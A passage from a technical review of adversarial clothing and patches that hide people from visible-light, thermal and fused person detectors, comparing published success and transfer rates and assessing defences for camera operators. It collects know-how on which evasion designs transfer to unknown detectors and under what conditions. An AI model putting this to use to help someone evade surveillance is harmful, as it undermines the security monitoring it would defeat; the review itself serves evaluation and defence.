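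New methods also tend to have their highest success rates in the papers that introduce them. UV-Attack had a success rate of 85.8 per cent with varied poses in its own paper, about twice its rate in Yan and colleagues' test. *PADetBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares attacks in simulation, found success rates against person detection were typically below 20 per cent. Some attacks on some detectors had negative rates, meaning the detector found its targets more easily with the pattern than without it.

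### Camouflage built from tiles

*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) builds camouflage from small tiles and optimizes both the tiles and their arrangement. On rendered people, a pattern made on YOLOv8 succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time on YOLOv5, 63.2 per cent on YOLO26 and 97.2 per cent on FCOS. The YOLO26 result is notable because that model appeared in 2026, and most published patterns made on YOLOv2 barely affect recent YOLO versions.

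Their tests include a random, unoptimized camouflage, which hid 12.8 per cent of people from YOLOv5 overall. In a separate digital test by distance and viewing angle, this control did much better at some positions:

| Position of the camera | Random camouflage | AdvTiles | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 metres away | 16.8% | 95.9% | 79.1 |
| 9 metres away | 32.2% | 60.8% | 28.6 |
| Front view | 24.0% | 98.3% | 74.3 |
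| Side view (90°) | 49.3% | 96.1% | 46.8 |

At 9 metres, AdvTiles still hides most people, but its advantage over the control is less than 30 points. Many surveillance cameras are at least that far from the people they film.

Covering more of the body also helped older patterns. Repeating the T-SEA patch across all the clothing raised its success rate on YOLOv5 from 41.2 to 94.6 per cent, close to the 97.5 per cent for AdvTiles. New clothing methods may therefore get much of their advantage over old patches from covering a larger area.

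Wang and colleagues also made real clothes from their pattern. The clothes hid the wearer more than 90 per cent of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. But the main text doesn't name the detector or give the number of frames, so the result doesn't show whether the printed pattern transfers.

### Printed patterns on detectors not used to make them

Few studies both test printed patterns on other detectors and state how many images or clips they used. Tan and colleagues filmed people in adversarial T-shirts from 2 to 4 metres away and took 160 images per patch from the videos. They describe the shirts as transferring robustly between detectors, but report only "some attack effectiveness" on Faster R-CNN. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) uses 200 video clips and reports success rates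 of about 60 to 86 per cent across detectors, measured over whole sequences. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports that printed clothing also worked on unseen thermal detectors.

| Study | Physical sample | Detectors not used to make the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 60 photographs per poster, 40 per shirt | Several, including FCOS |
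| Tan and colleagues | 160 images per patch | Several, depending on the patch |
| *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* | 200 video clips | Several |
| *UV-Attack* | Video, no frame count for the transfer test | Several, including Mask R-CNN and Deformable DETR |
| Yan and colleagues | Drone video of one wearer, no frame count | RetinaNet, SSD, YOLOv3, YOLOv8 |
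| Wei and colleagues | 120 photographs per patch | Only adversarially trained copies |
| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* | 180 trials | Detector not named |
| Wang and colleagues | Sample size not given | Detector not named |

The 180 trials consist of 20 at each of nine combinations of distance and angle. The greatest distance was 1.5 metres, which the paper calls "far-range" for surveillance. The paper also shows printed patches in offices and corridors, but only in example pictures. Like the 2019 footage by Thys and colleagues, these pictures show that a printed patch can work.

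UV-Attack gives the clearest comparison of the two losses because it reports success rates for the same detectors in digital tests and on camera. The researchers printed a texture made using Fast R-CNN onto long-sleeved tops and trousers and filmed people moving in them.

| Detector | Rendered clothing | Printed clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fast R-CNN (the source) | 98.4% | 82% |
| Mask R-CNN | 93.5% | 78% |
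| Deformable DETR | 68.2% | 65% |

The printed clothes kept about five-sixths of the rendered clothing's success rate on the source detector and on Mask R-CNN, and nearly all of it on Deformable DETR, so printing doesn't seem to have made transfer any harder. Deformable DETR is the more informative target because Mask R-CNN is closely related to the source, and Huang and colleagues found that transfer can drop sharply between detector families even on screen. The printed clothes did much worse on SSD, and the results for RetinaNet, FCOS and YOLOv8 varied considerably with the confidence threshold.

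The two columns aren't fully comparable. The rendered people kept a fixed pose, while the people on video moved freely, which should have made the physical test harder. But the physical test used an overlap threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.1, so it counted more misplaced boxes as successes. The published rates for printed clothes also vary on the source model, from 82 per cent in this comparison to 85 per cent in the paper's introduction and 92 to 98 per cent in a separate test in six settings, with 100 frames from each video. This 16-point range on one detector is almost as large as the 17-point difference between Fast R-CNN and Deformable DETR.

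## Thermal and visible-thermal detectors

Nearly all the results so far come from cameras that record visible light. A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so it also works in the dark. Each pixel in its greyscale image represents a temperature. A printed shirt has much the same temperature all over, so a pattern that is obvious in a visible-light image is largely missing from the thermal image. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* that, conversely, changes in a person's heat don't affect the visible image.

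A thermal detector hardly receives a printed pattern, so optimizing the pattern on more or better source detectors wouldn't help. In a failure to transfer between models, such as when a YOLOv2 patch fails on Faster R-CNN, the second detector does receive the pattern but responds to it differently.

The thermal detector itself may be just as easy to fool. In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) applied the 2019 method of Thys and colleagues to greyscale thermal images and digitally pasted the resulting patch into them. The patch lowered a thermal YOLOv3's AP by 75 points. They didn't test it with a real camera, because printing can't reproduce a thermal image and the patch had too much fine detail to recreate as heat.

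### Colour and sunlight

Colour does have some effect on a thermal image in daylight, because dark surfaces heat up more in the sun than pale ones. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, used this to design colour patterns that hide vehicles in both kinds of image. They assume that a surface warms to a temperature $T$ at which its net heat loss to surroundings at temperature $T_0$ balances the sunlight it absorbs:

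$$\varepsilon\sigma\,(T^4 - T_0^4) = \alpha G$$

$\alpha$ is the share of sunlight that the colour absorbs, about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. $G$ is the strength of the sunlight, $\varepsilon$ describes how readily the material gives off heat, and $\sigma$ is a physical constant. If $G$ is zero, both sides of the equation are zero and every colour has the same temperature as the surroundings. Long and colleagues expect the effect in both cloudy and sunny weather, but by their formula it should fade after dark, when operators depend most on thermal cameras.

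Patterns designed with a model of this heating succeeded on thermal images 67 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with 21 to 23 per cent for patterns designed without it. Plain coloured boards succeeded 5 to 11 per cent of the time. All these tests used vehicles. On a person, body heat would also affect the fabric's temperature, so the results may not carry over to clothing.

### Thermal patterns since 2021

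Zhu, Li and colleagues made the first physical pattern against a thermal person detector, a board held in front of the body. A year later, *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) presented clothing that worked from several angles. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (2023), *Adversarial Infrared Curves* (2023) and *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024) used simpler shapes. In 2026, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* used a 3D model of a person to design clothing for every viewing angle.

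Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, describe their pattern as the first universal one for thermal detectors and say that earlier patterns had to be optimized for each person or scene. But the patterns from the 2021 and 2022 studies were already universal in the usual sense, because both studies minimized an average loss over many pedestrians.

### The effect of a random pattern

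Controls are particularly important for thermal patterns because any cold area on the body removes part of the warm shape that the detector learned to find. The table shows how much of the effect on the source detector occurs without optimization. All three tests were digital.

| Study and measure | Plain area | Random pattern | Optimized pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2021: fall in YOLOv3's AP, in points | 30 | 25 | 64 |
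| Zhu and colleagues, 2022: fall in YOLOv3's AP, in points | 30 | 58 | 88 |
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*: success rate on YOLOv9 | not given | 38% | 86% |

In the 2022 study, a random pattern had about two-thirds of the effect of the optimized one. The gap was wider with real clothing, where the optimized pattern lowered AP by 65 points, the random one by 28 and ordinary clothes by 4.

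These controls make the early transfer results look weak. The 2021 pattern, made on YOLOv3, lowered the AP of Cascade R-CNN by 12 points and that of RetinaNet by 26, while a blank board lowered YOLOv3's AP by 30. The 2022 pattern lowered the AP of Deformable DETR, RetinaNet and Libra R-CNN by 14, 25 and 33 points, while a random pattern lowered YOLOv3's by 58. Covering alone could therefore explain all of the apparent transfer, although the other detectors may be less sensitive to covering than YOLOv3. Neither study reports a control for them.

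### Clothing made on thermal YOLOv9

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* has the widest test of thermal clothing on detectors it wasn't optimized for. The researchers optimized one pattern on YOLOv9 and another on an ensemble of YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR. They then tested both on rendered people with nine other detectors.

| Target detectors | Made on YOLOv9 | Made on the ensemble | Closest relative in the ensemble |
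|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7, YOLOv8, YOLO11 | 50–58% | 76–80% | YOLOv9 |
| Mask R-CNN, Cascade R-CNN | 40–43% | 70–73% | Faster R-CNN |
| DETR, DINO, DDQ, DAB-DETR | 26–31% | 70–81% | Deformable DETR |

As with visible-light patterns, the YOLOv9 pattern works best on other YOLO versions and worst on DETR-type models. A random pattern hid 38 per cent of people from YOLOv9, but the study does not report how many a random pattern hides from the nine target models. The YOLOv9 pattern's results are barely above 38 per cent for the two-stage models and below it for the DETR-type models, so they could reflect weak transfer or none.

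The ensemble results are more convincing. Both patterns came from the same procedure and presumably cover about the same area, so the YOLOv9 pattern can serve as a rough control. The ensemble pattern outperforms it by 22 to 51 points on every target, a difference that the covered area alone can't explain.

Still, calling these targets "unseen" somewhat overstates how new they are. The last column shows that each is closely related to a detector in the ensemble. Mask R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN extend Faster R-CNN, and the four transformer models are DETR or derive from it. The test included no detector from a fourth family, such as SSD or FCOS.

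The 2022 study's ensemble had two YOLO versions, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, but no transformer. The resulting pattern lowered AP by 58 points on RetinaNet and 67 on Libra R-CNN, but by only 25 on Deformable DETR. Zhu and colleagues attribute the weak result to using only convolutional models. An operator whose detector is unlike any in the attacker's ensemble may therefore face a lower risk than the 70 to 81 per cent suggests.

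Wu and colleagues and Tan and colleagues found that adding Faster R-CNN to a YOLO source made visible patches weaker on other YOLO models. The thermal ensembles avoided this problem, possibly because the loss in the 2026 thermal study counts only the highest relevant score from each detector, so a detector with many candidate boxes can't dominate the sum. The thermal researchers didn't test this explanation.

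### Real clothing, distance and weather

Volunteers also wore the clothing in front of a thermal camera. Against YOLOv9, the pattern made on that model succeeded 80 per cent of the time indoors and 77 per cent outdoors. Random patterns succeeded 27 and 23 per cent of the time, and ordinary clothes 7 and 8 per cent. The ensemble clothing succeeded 57 to 68 per cent of the time on YOLOv7, YOLOv8, YOLO11, Mask R-CNN, Cascade R-CNN and DINO, compared with 19 to 50 per cent for the clothing made on YOLOv9 alone. On each of these six detectors, the ensemble pattern's success rate on real clothing was at least four-fifths of its digital rate.

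All these rates are for a confidence threshold of 0.7, which is fairly high. Success rates fell at lower thresholds, but the optimized pattern still succeeded much more often than the random one.

The clothing became less effective under several ordinary conditions, even against its own source model. Its success rate dropped quickly beyond about 8 metres, and fell from 81 to 61 per cent when standing volunteers crossed their arms. On days above 30 °C, its cool areas come close to body temperature, so the pattern loses contrast.

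Studies disagree on how distance affects transfer. In *Adversarial Infrared Geometry*, a pattern of lines succeeded on Faster R-CNN in 57 per cent of cases at 2 metres and in none at 4 metres. In *Adversarial Infrared Curves*, transfer to DETR increased with distance and reached 100 per cent at 7.8 metres. The second paper suggests that its physical tests were easier than its digital ones because the people looked alike and the backgrounds were simple. A transfer rate measured at one distance in one setting is therefore a poor guide to the rate elsewhere.

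### Transfer rates from preselected people

Some thermal studies measure transfer in a way that makes it look stronger. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* and *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* tested other detectors only on images that had already fooled YOLOv3. A person whom one detector misses is probably small, blurred or faint in the thermal image, and so easier to hide from other detectors too. Even so, transfer was limited. The first study reports 20 per cent transfer to DETR and 30 to 59 per cent to four convolutional detectors, and the second reports 4.5 to 6 per cent to DETR and at most 56 per cent to any model.

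Hu and colleagues published the largest table of transfer between thermal detectors, with nine detectors as both sources and targets. Their YOLOv3 pattern hides 62 per cent of people from YOLOv3, 58 to 60 per cent from three two-stage detectors, and 14 to 26 per cent from two DETR-type models. Their DETR pattern hides only 20 per cent of people from DETR itself but 80 to 90 per cent from the two-stage detectors.

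Preselection would explain this. DETR's own rate, 20.20 per cent, corresponds to 20 people out of 99. The rates on the three two-stage detectors are exactly 80, 85 and 90 per cent, which is consistent with Hu and colleagues having tested only those 20 people. Other rows also fit. The Mask R-CNN pattern's rate of 85.05 per cent on its own model corresponds to 91 people out of 107, and its 90.11 per cent on Faster R-CNN to 82 out of 91. The paper doesn't mention such a selection, so this is an inference from the figures.

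If the YOLOv3 pattern's 60 per cent success rate on Faster R-CNN covers only the 98 people whom YOLOv3 had missed, the pattern hid 59 of those people from Faster R-CNN. The test group had 157 people, so the pattern hid at least 38 per cent of the group from Faster R-CNN. The rate for the whole group is probably below 60 per cent, because the 59 people whom YOLOv3 still detected were harder to hide.

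One of Hu and colleagues' results for the detector YOLOX also calls for caution. The pattern they optimized on LLVIP, a night-time dataset, hid 53 per cent of the people there, while a pattern made for YOLOX on a different dataset hid 94 per cent. A pattern optimized on LLVIP shouldn't do 41 percentage points worse there than one made on other data, so either the search stopped far short of the best pattern or the two tests weren't comparable.

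### Defences for thermal detectors

Adversarial training gave very different results in the two thermal studies from 2026. Hu and colleagues retrained YOLOv3 on images containing their pattern, and the pattern's success rate fell from 86 to 28 per cent. A new pattern optimized against the retrained detector reached only 37 per cent. Repairing the image before detection was much less effective and left the success rate at 66 per cent.

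In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, the same kind of defence lowered the success rate only from 86 to 75 per cent. The researchers kept attack images to a tenth of the training set because a larger share reduced the detector's AP on clean images by more than 10 points. Hu and colleagues used a far larger share and don't report clean accuracy after retraining, so their better result may have come with a loss of accuracy on clean images.

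### Combining two kinds of image

A visible-thermal system has to combine information from its two cameras at some point. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, distinguish four designs:

| Design | How the system combines the two images |
|---|---|
| Early fusion | It joins the images before a single network processes them |
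| Middle fusion | Separate parts of the network extract features from each image, and later layers process the combined features |
| Late fusion | Each image gets its own predictions, and the system merges these into one result |
| Independent | Two complete detectors run side by side, and each gives its own result |

Whether a system uses separate detectors or fuses the two images affects what happens when a pattern fools only one camera. Suppose a person scores 0.2 in the visible image and 0.8 in the thermal image, and the detection threshold is 0.6. Separate detectors still find the person if the operator treats either result as an alarm. A late-fusion system that averaged the scores would get 0.5 and miss the person. Real systems may merge scores by more complex rules, and early and middle fusion don't produce separate scores. But in any fused design, a disturbance in one image can affect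 the combined result.

### Clothing designed for both cameras

Zhu and colleagues designed clothing with a visible and a thermal pattern, optimized together. They attacked three fused detectors from one research project (Prob-E, Prob-M and Prob-L, which use early, middle and late fusion) and an independent pair of YOLO11 detectors. They made each piece of clothing for the detector they tested it on, so the results are white-box.

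| Detector | Random pattern, digital | Optimized, digital | Random pattern, physical | Optimized, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prob-E | 15.6% | 100.0% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
| Prob-M | 12.0% | 100.0% | 21.5% | 76.5% |
| Prob-L | 3.4% | 99.8% | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| YOLO11, visible | 0.2% | 98.8% | 8.8% | 61.2% |
| YOLO11, thermal | 0.6% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 64.4% |
| Average | 6.4% | 99.6% | 14.2% | 71.0% |

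The physical test used 5,220 pairs of images of five volunteers, taken at 2 to 15 metres from all sides. Ordinary clothes had a success rate of 9 to 20 per cent, about the same as the random pattern, so the detectors evidently missed some people whatever they wore. The optimized clothing's success rate was 52 to 64 percentage points higher than the random pattern's, so covering explains little of the result. The YOLO11 rows give results for each camera separately, and the share of people who escape both detectors at once may be lower.

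The random pattern had almost no effect on thermal YOLO11 in the digital test, while random cold patches hid 38 per cent of people from thermal YOLOv9 in the other 2026 study. The two studies used different patterns, detectors and thresholds.

### Transfer to other visible-thermal detectors

For the digital transfer test, Zhu and colleagues added four detectors that they had not used for optimization. The table shows success rates in per cent, with these four detectors in the last four rows. The last column is for a pattern optimized on Prob-E, Prob-M, Prob-L and the YOLO11 pair together.

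| Target | Made on Prob-E | Made on Prob-M | Made on Prob-L | Made on YOLO11 pair | Made on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prob-E (early) | 100.0 | 81.8 | 92.8 | 61.0 | 99.8 |
| Prob-M (middle) | 99.0 | 100.0 | 94.6 | 86.4 | 100.0 |
| Prob-L (late) | 11.2 | 39.0 | 99.8 | 38.2 | 99.4 |
| YOLO11 pair (independent) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 98.4 | 96.2 |
| RPN-E (early) | 95.4 | 92.4 | 91.2 | 87.0 | 94.8 |
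| AR-CNN (middle) | 67.8 | 64.4 | 71.2 | 42.0 | 76.4 |
| RPN-L (late) | 96.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 | 78.6 | 97.4 |
| Deformable DETR pair (independent) | 48.6 | 70.6 | 91.8 | 70.4 | 99.0 |

The ensemble pattern succeeds 76 to 99 per cent of the time on the four new detectors, while the best single-source pattern reaches 95.4, 71.2, 97.0 and 91.8 per cent. The ensemble gains about 5 percentage points on AR-CNN, 7 on the Deformable DETR pair, and a negligible amount on the other two. Zhu and colleagues conclude that combining fusion designs effectively improves transfer, but the main benefit is that an attacker doesn't have to guess which source will work best.

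As in the thermal test, the new detectors aren't entirely new, because the ensemble contains all four fusion designs and each target therefore shares its design with one of the source models. Only the single-source columns show whether a pattern transfers to an unfamiliar design, and their results follow no consistent rule. The Prob-E pattern succeeds 11 per cent of the time on one late-fusion detector and 96 per cent on another. AR-CNN uses middle fusion, yet the pattern made on the middle-fusion Prob-M does slightly worse on it than those made on Prob-E and Prob-L.

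Differences between individual models seem to matter more than the fusion design. RPN-E and RPN-L are both versions of an older system, and every pattern hides at least 79 per cent of people from them. Zhu and colleagues say all their detectors find ordinary pedestrians with high confidence, but give no success rates for ordinary clothes or random patterns on the four new targets. The two RPN models might miss many people in any busy two-band pattern.

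By contrast, patterns made on the three fused detectors hide at most 1 per cent of people from the YOLO11 pair, although they do well on most other targets. This may be partly because the pair runs two independent detectors, whereas a pattern that lowers a fused detector's shared score doesn't have to work on each image separately. That can't be the whole reason, because the same patterns hide 49 to 92 per cent of people from the Deformable DETR pair, which is also independent.

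### A second camera as a safeguard

Researchers often describe a second type of sensor as a protection. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (Hu and Shi, 2023) calls two-band detection more reliable than either band alone, and Wei and colleagues write that combining the sensors has stopped existing single-band attacks. The physics supports them for printed patterns, because a person in a patterned shirt still looks warm to a thermal camera, and an independent thermal detector should find him as usual.

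The case is less settled for fused detectors, where a visible pattern could still lower the common score. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this, because they compared their clothing only with other two-band patterns. Long and colleagues included AdvPatch, a purely visible pattern, in their vehicle tests, and it succeeded 22 to 42 per cent of the time, against 2 to 19 per cent for random patches. But where they report visible and thermal results separately for their own pattern, the combined rate is the average of the two. The AdvPatch figures may therefore come mostly from the visible images, and they don't show how often a vehicle went undetected in both the visible and thermal images.

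Patterns designed for both bands weaken the protection, but early ones depended on favourable conditions. Wei and colleagues reported a success rate above 80 per cent for their two-band patch in 2023. When Zhu and colleagues tested that method, it reached 3 to 28 per cent digitally and 21 to 33 per cent on camera. Long and colleagues explain that such patches are optimized on a single pair of images and work poorly in other scenes. The method also needed scores from the detectors it attacked, which someone walking past a camera doesn't have.

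The 2026 clothing removes both limits, at least in simulation. One fixed pattern works from all sides and transfers to detectors whose scores the attacker never sees. Its success rate stayed at 70 per cent or more against the eight defences that Zhu and colleagues tried. Other groups are still improving two-band patterns. *MEC-Patch* (2026) models how materials emit heat, but it treats the patch as flat and leaves curved surfaces to later work.

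The protection also depends on usable images from both cameras. At night the visible camera may contribute little, and a system that then relies on the thermal image is again vulnerable to purely thermal patterns. On a hot day the thermal pattern may fade, which helps an operator whose thermal detector can raise an alarm by itself.

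## What the figures mean when the target model is unknown

Most of the success rates so far give the share of single images in which a detector misses the wearer. An operator usually needs to know the chance that someone crosses the camera's view without the system reporting them at all. These rates don't give that chance, even for a known detector. If the attacker doesn't know the model, it is also uncertain which rate applies.

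### From single frames to a whole encounter

Suppose a detector misses the wearer in 30 per cent of frames, and an alarm goes off at the first detection. The chance of getting through ten frames without an alarm also depends on how correlated the misses are. If they are independent, the chance is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 0.000006. If they are fully correlated, the pattern works either for the whole encounter or not at all, and the chance is 0.3.

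Real footage falls between these extremes. Successive frames show the same person in nearly the same pose and light, so misses tend to come in runs, but people also turn, walk and come closer, which can end a run. The fourth column of the table shows an intermediate case, in which the overall miss rate is still 30 per cent and the frame after a miss has a 90 per cent chance of also being a miss.

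| Frames in view | Time at 25 frames a second | Independent misses | Misses in runs | Fully correlated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 seconds | 0.000006 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 2 seconds | practically 0 | 0.002 | 0.30 |
| 250 | 10 seconds | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.30 |

Short runs of misses affect the risk greatly over half a second but hardly at all over ten seconds. The risk stays high in a long encounter only if the cause of the misses lasts throughout, for example if the detector responds badly to the pattern from every angle.

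The chance of going unnoticed throughout an encounter also can't exceed the miss rate in its least favourable part. When Huang and colleagues filmed people in printed AdvSerial clothing, YOLOv5n, the model used to make the pattern, detected them in 9 per cent of frames while they stood and 36 per cent while they walked. Someone who does both therefore goes unnoticed in at most 64 per cent of encounters, however strongly the misses are correlated. Patterns made on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 had success rates close to zero from a few angles behind the wearer, so turning could be enough to get the wearer detected.

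The chance of escaping an alarm also depends on how many detections trigger it. An operator may ignore isolated detections to avoid false alarms. If a detector misses a person in 70 per cent of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses them in ten frames out of ten is about 3 per cent. If the alarm needs three detections in those ten frames, the chance of escaping it rises to 38 per cent.

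A tracker, which links detections over time, can have the opposite effect because it keeps a person's track for a while after the last detection. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) gives the example of a tracker that does this for 60 frames, or two seconds at 30 frames a second. A hiding pattern would have to work in at least 60 consecutive frames to guarantee breaking the track.

### Evidence from traffic signs

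Two studies of traffic signs compared how often a pattern works in single frames with how often it works over a whole encounter. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed five printed patterns on stop signs and used the measured detection rates in a simulation of a self-driving car. The patterns succeeded in 5 to 71 per cent of frames on average, but the car never ran a stop sign at 25 to 35 miles an hour. One pattern hid the sign in 53 per cent of frames on average, but in only about 10 per cent at 15 to 20 metres, just before the car had to brake at 30 miles an hour, and by then the tracker was already following the sign.

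The 71 per cent figure overstates the pattern's effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges up to 45 metres, and YOLOv2 couldn't detect even an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres. YOLOv2's average miss rate for the ordinary sign over the same ranges is 66 per cent, so the pattern added only about 5 points.

The simulation also favoured the car by dropping detections at random at the measured rate. This treats misses within each distance range as independent, so the study doesn't show what would happen if real misses came in long runs.

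Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that three of four commercial car models remember a sign. After seeing it for one second, they still had it in memory a minute later, until the car passed the spot. A hiding pattern then has to work all the way along the approach. The study divides the approach into $m$ segments, each just long enough for the car to register the sign, and multiplies the success rates $f_j$ in the segments:

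$$P(\text{hidden throughout}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j$$

If a pattern never works in the first of two segments and always works in the second, its average success rate is 50 per cent, but the product of the two rates is zero. Across six detectors not used as sources, three kinds of hiding pattern had an average success rate of 39 per cent per frame and 13 per cent by a version of this formula. The formula assumes that the segments are independent. If they aren't, the true rate can be higher, up to the lowest $f_j$.

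A surveillance system that logs the first detection of a person similarly keeps that entry even if it misses the person later. But the 13 per cent figure for signs can't be applied to clothing, because people, unlike signs, move.

### How long people stay undetected

For people, the most direct evidence is the number of consecutive frames a detector misses. Huang and colleagues simulated a road junction with a camera 4.5 metres up and recorded the longest run of missed frames in each video sequence. For the AdvSerial pattern on its source model, YOLOv2, the median was about 11 frames and the maximum about 29. They give no frame rate for the simulation, but at 25 frames a second, the rate of the camera in their physical tests, these runs would last 0.44 and 1.16 seconds.

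The pattern succeeds on about 90 per cent of single images, which still leaves about one detection in every ten frames. These are white-box results, so they don't show how long the runs between detections would be on an unknown detector.

Huang and colleagues also measured the longest loss, in frames, for four trackers:

| Tracker | Ordinary clothing | AdvReal | AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 10 | 39 | 74 |
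| ByteTrack | 8 | 17 | 47 |
| QDTrack | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| SiamRPN++ | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The trackers' longest losses of people in ordinary clothing were 6 to 13 frames, so a short gap alone isn't a sign of an attack. DeepSORT and ByteTrack rely heavily on the detector's boxes, and their longest losses with AdvSerial would last about 3 and 2 seconds respectively at 25 frames a second. QDTrack also compares appearance between frames, and its longest loss didn't change, though its overall failure rate rose from 15 to 29 per cent. SiamRPN++ follows a stored image of the person without using a detector, so the pattern hardly affected it. But something else has to pick out each new person before such a tracker can follow them.

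Cao and colleagues measured gaps with a real camera by driving a car at about 7 kilometres an hour towards a person standing still with a printed patch on the chest. At 30 frames a second, the longest gap was 12 frames with AdvPatch, 9 with T-SEA and 5 with a third older method. With their own P³A patch, the longest gap was 69 frames, or 2.3 seconds, and covered roughly the last 4 metres before the car reached the person.

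A gap at that point is about the worst possible for a car, but for a security camera the same video would probably count as a detection. The approach from 20 metres took about ten seconds and no gap lasted longer than 2.3 seconds, so the detector must have found the person several times. Because the test involved only one person in one position, it doesn't show how much such gaps vary.

### Averaging over models

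An attacker who doesn't know the target model faces a range of possible success rates. If model $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being the one in use, and the pattern's success rate on it is $s_i$, the expected success rate is

$$\bar{s} = \sum_i p_i\, s_i$$

The table uses the thermal clothing results from the previous section as an example. Its first three rows average the digital success rates within each family, and the last two combine the families using made-up probabilities.

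| Target | Pattern made on YOLOv9 | Ensemble pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Three YOLO versions | 54% | 78% |
| Two two-stage detectors | 42% | 71% |
| Four DETR-type detectors | 29% | 75% |
| 60% YOLO, 10% two-stage, 30% DETR-type | 45% | 77% |
| 30% YOLO, 10% two-stage, 60% DETR-type | 38% | 76% |

When the attacker doesn't know the target model, the YOLOv9 pattern's expected success is roughly half the 86 per cent it achieves on its source detector. Some of that remaining success may come simply from covering part of the person. The ensemble pattern does about equally well under both sets of probabilities, so keeping the model secret gives little protection against it, at least among these nine detectors.

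The average describes the attacker's prospects before the attempt, but each operator runs one model for every frame. Suppose two models are equally likely, and the pattern hides the wearer in 20 per cent of frames with the first and 98 per cent with the second. The average is 59 per cent, and applying that rate to ten independent frames gives a 0.5 per cent chance of going unnoticed in all of them. The correct method is to calculate the chance for each model and then average the results. The chance is practically zero with the first model and 82 per cent with the second, or 41 per cent overall. Averaging the models first can therefore make the risk look far too small.

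In a 2024 study, Wang and colleagues found such a spread among commercial cars. They made hiding patterns using public versions of YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then tested the patterns on the closed sign-recognition systems of four recent car models. In 28 of 30 combinations of pattern and system, the pattern failed in all three runs. In the other two, both against one car's stop-sign recognition, it worked in all three. The overall success rate of 6.7 per cent therefore doesn't describe any of the systems well.

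Published transfer rates didn't predict which patterns would work. The two successful methods had average transfer rates of 19 and 46 per cent in their original papers, while a method with a reported rate of 90 per cent failed on every car. The cars' memory for signs may explain some of the failures, but not all, because every pattern also failed on the one model without such a memory.

Someone who relies on transfer gets no feedback before the attempt. Attacks that query the target and use its scores are a different threat, which these estimates don't cover. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack.

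### Two detectors at once

An operator can run two different detectors on the same images and raise an alarm if either finds a person. The wearer then has to evade both. If the pattern's success rates on the two detectors are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the chance of evading both lies within these limits:

$$\max(0,\; s_1+s_2-1)\;\le\; P(\text{both miss}) \;\le\; \min(s_1,s_2)$$

The upper limit holds because the two detectors can't both miss a person more often than the better one does. For the lower limit, if one detector misses 57 of 100 people and the other misses 68 of them, there are 125 misses among 100 people, so at least 25 people must escape both.

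*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* gives success rates for real clothing on the DETR-type detector DINO and on YOLOv8:

| Clothing | DINO | YOLOv8 | Both miss: limits | Both miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made on YOLOv9 | 18.6% | 50.1% | 0 to 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Made on the ensemble | 57.3% | 68.3% | 25.6 to 57.3% | 39.1% |

The true figures are probably higher than the independent estimate, because distance, blur and unusual poses make a person harder for both detectors to find. Measuring them would require testing both detectors on the same images. Even so, adding DINO to YOLOv8 would lower the single-source pattern's success from 50 per cent to at most 19 per cent. Against the ensemble pattern, the guaranteed reduction is smaller, from 68 to 57 per cent.

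The benefit depends on accepting an alarm from either detector. If the second detector has to confirm the first, the wearer needs to evade only one of them. The wearer's success rate is then at least 68 per cent with the ensemble clothing and between 50 and 69 per cent with the single-source clothing. Accepting an alarm from either detector also increases false alarms. If the two detectors raise false alarms in 1 and 2 per cent of empty scenes, the combination does so in 2 to 3 per cent.

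Two detectors running on one camera still have only one view of the person. Huang and colleagues recommend overlapping cameras, which view the person from different sides, and combining evidence over longer periods at the system level. They didn't test either measure, but overlapping cameras could plausibly help because the pattern is weaker at angles behind the wearer. Their advice to mount cameras at downward angles steeper than 45 degrees is harder to accept, because in their simulation the pattern still succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time at angles up to 60 degrees, and about 57 per cent of the time between 80 and 90 degrees.

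### Secrecy about the model

Weak transfer makes a pattern designed for one detector unreliable against an unknown one, as the old YOLOv2 patterns and most of the car tests showed. If the pattern fails, the system may report the wearer as usual. This is real protection for an operator whose main concern is someone using a published pattern.

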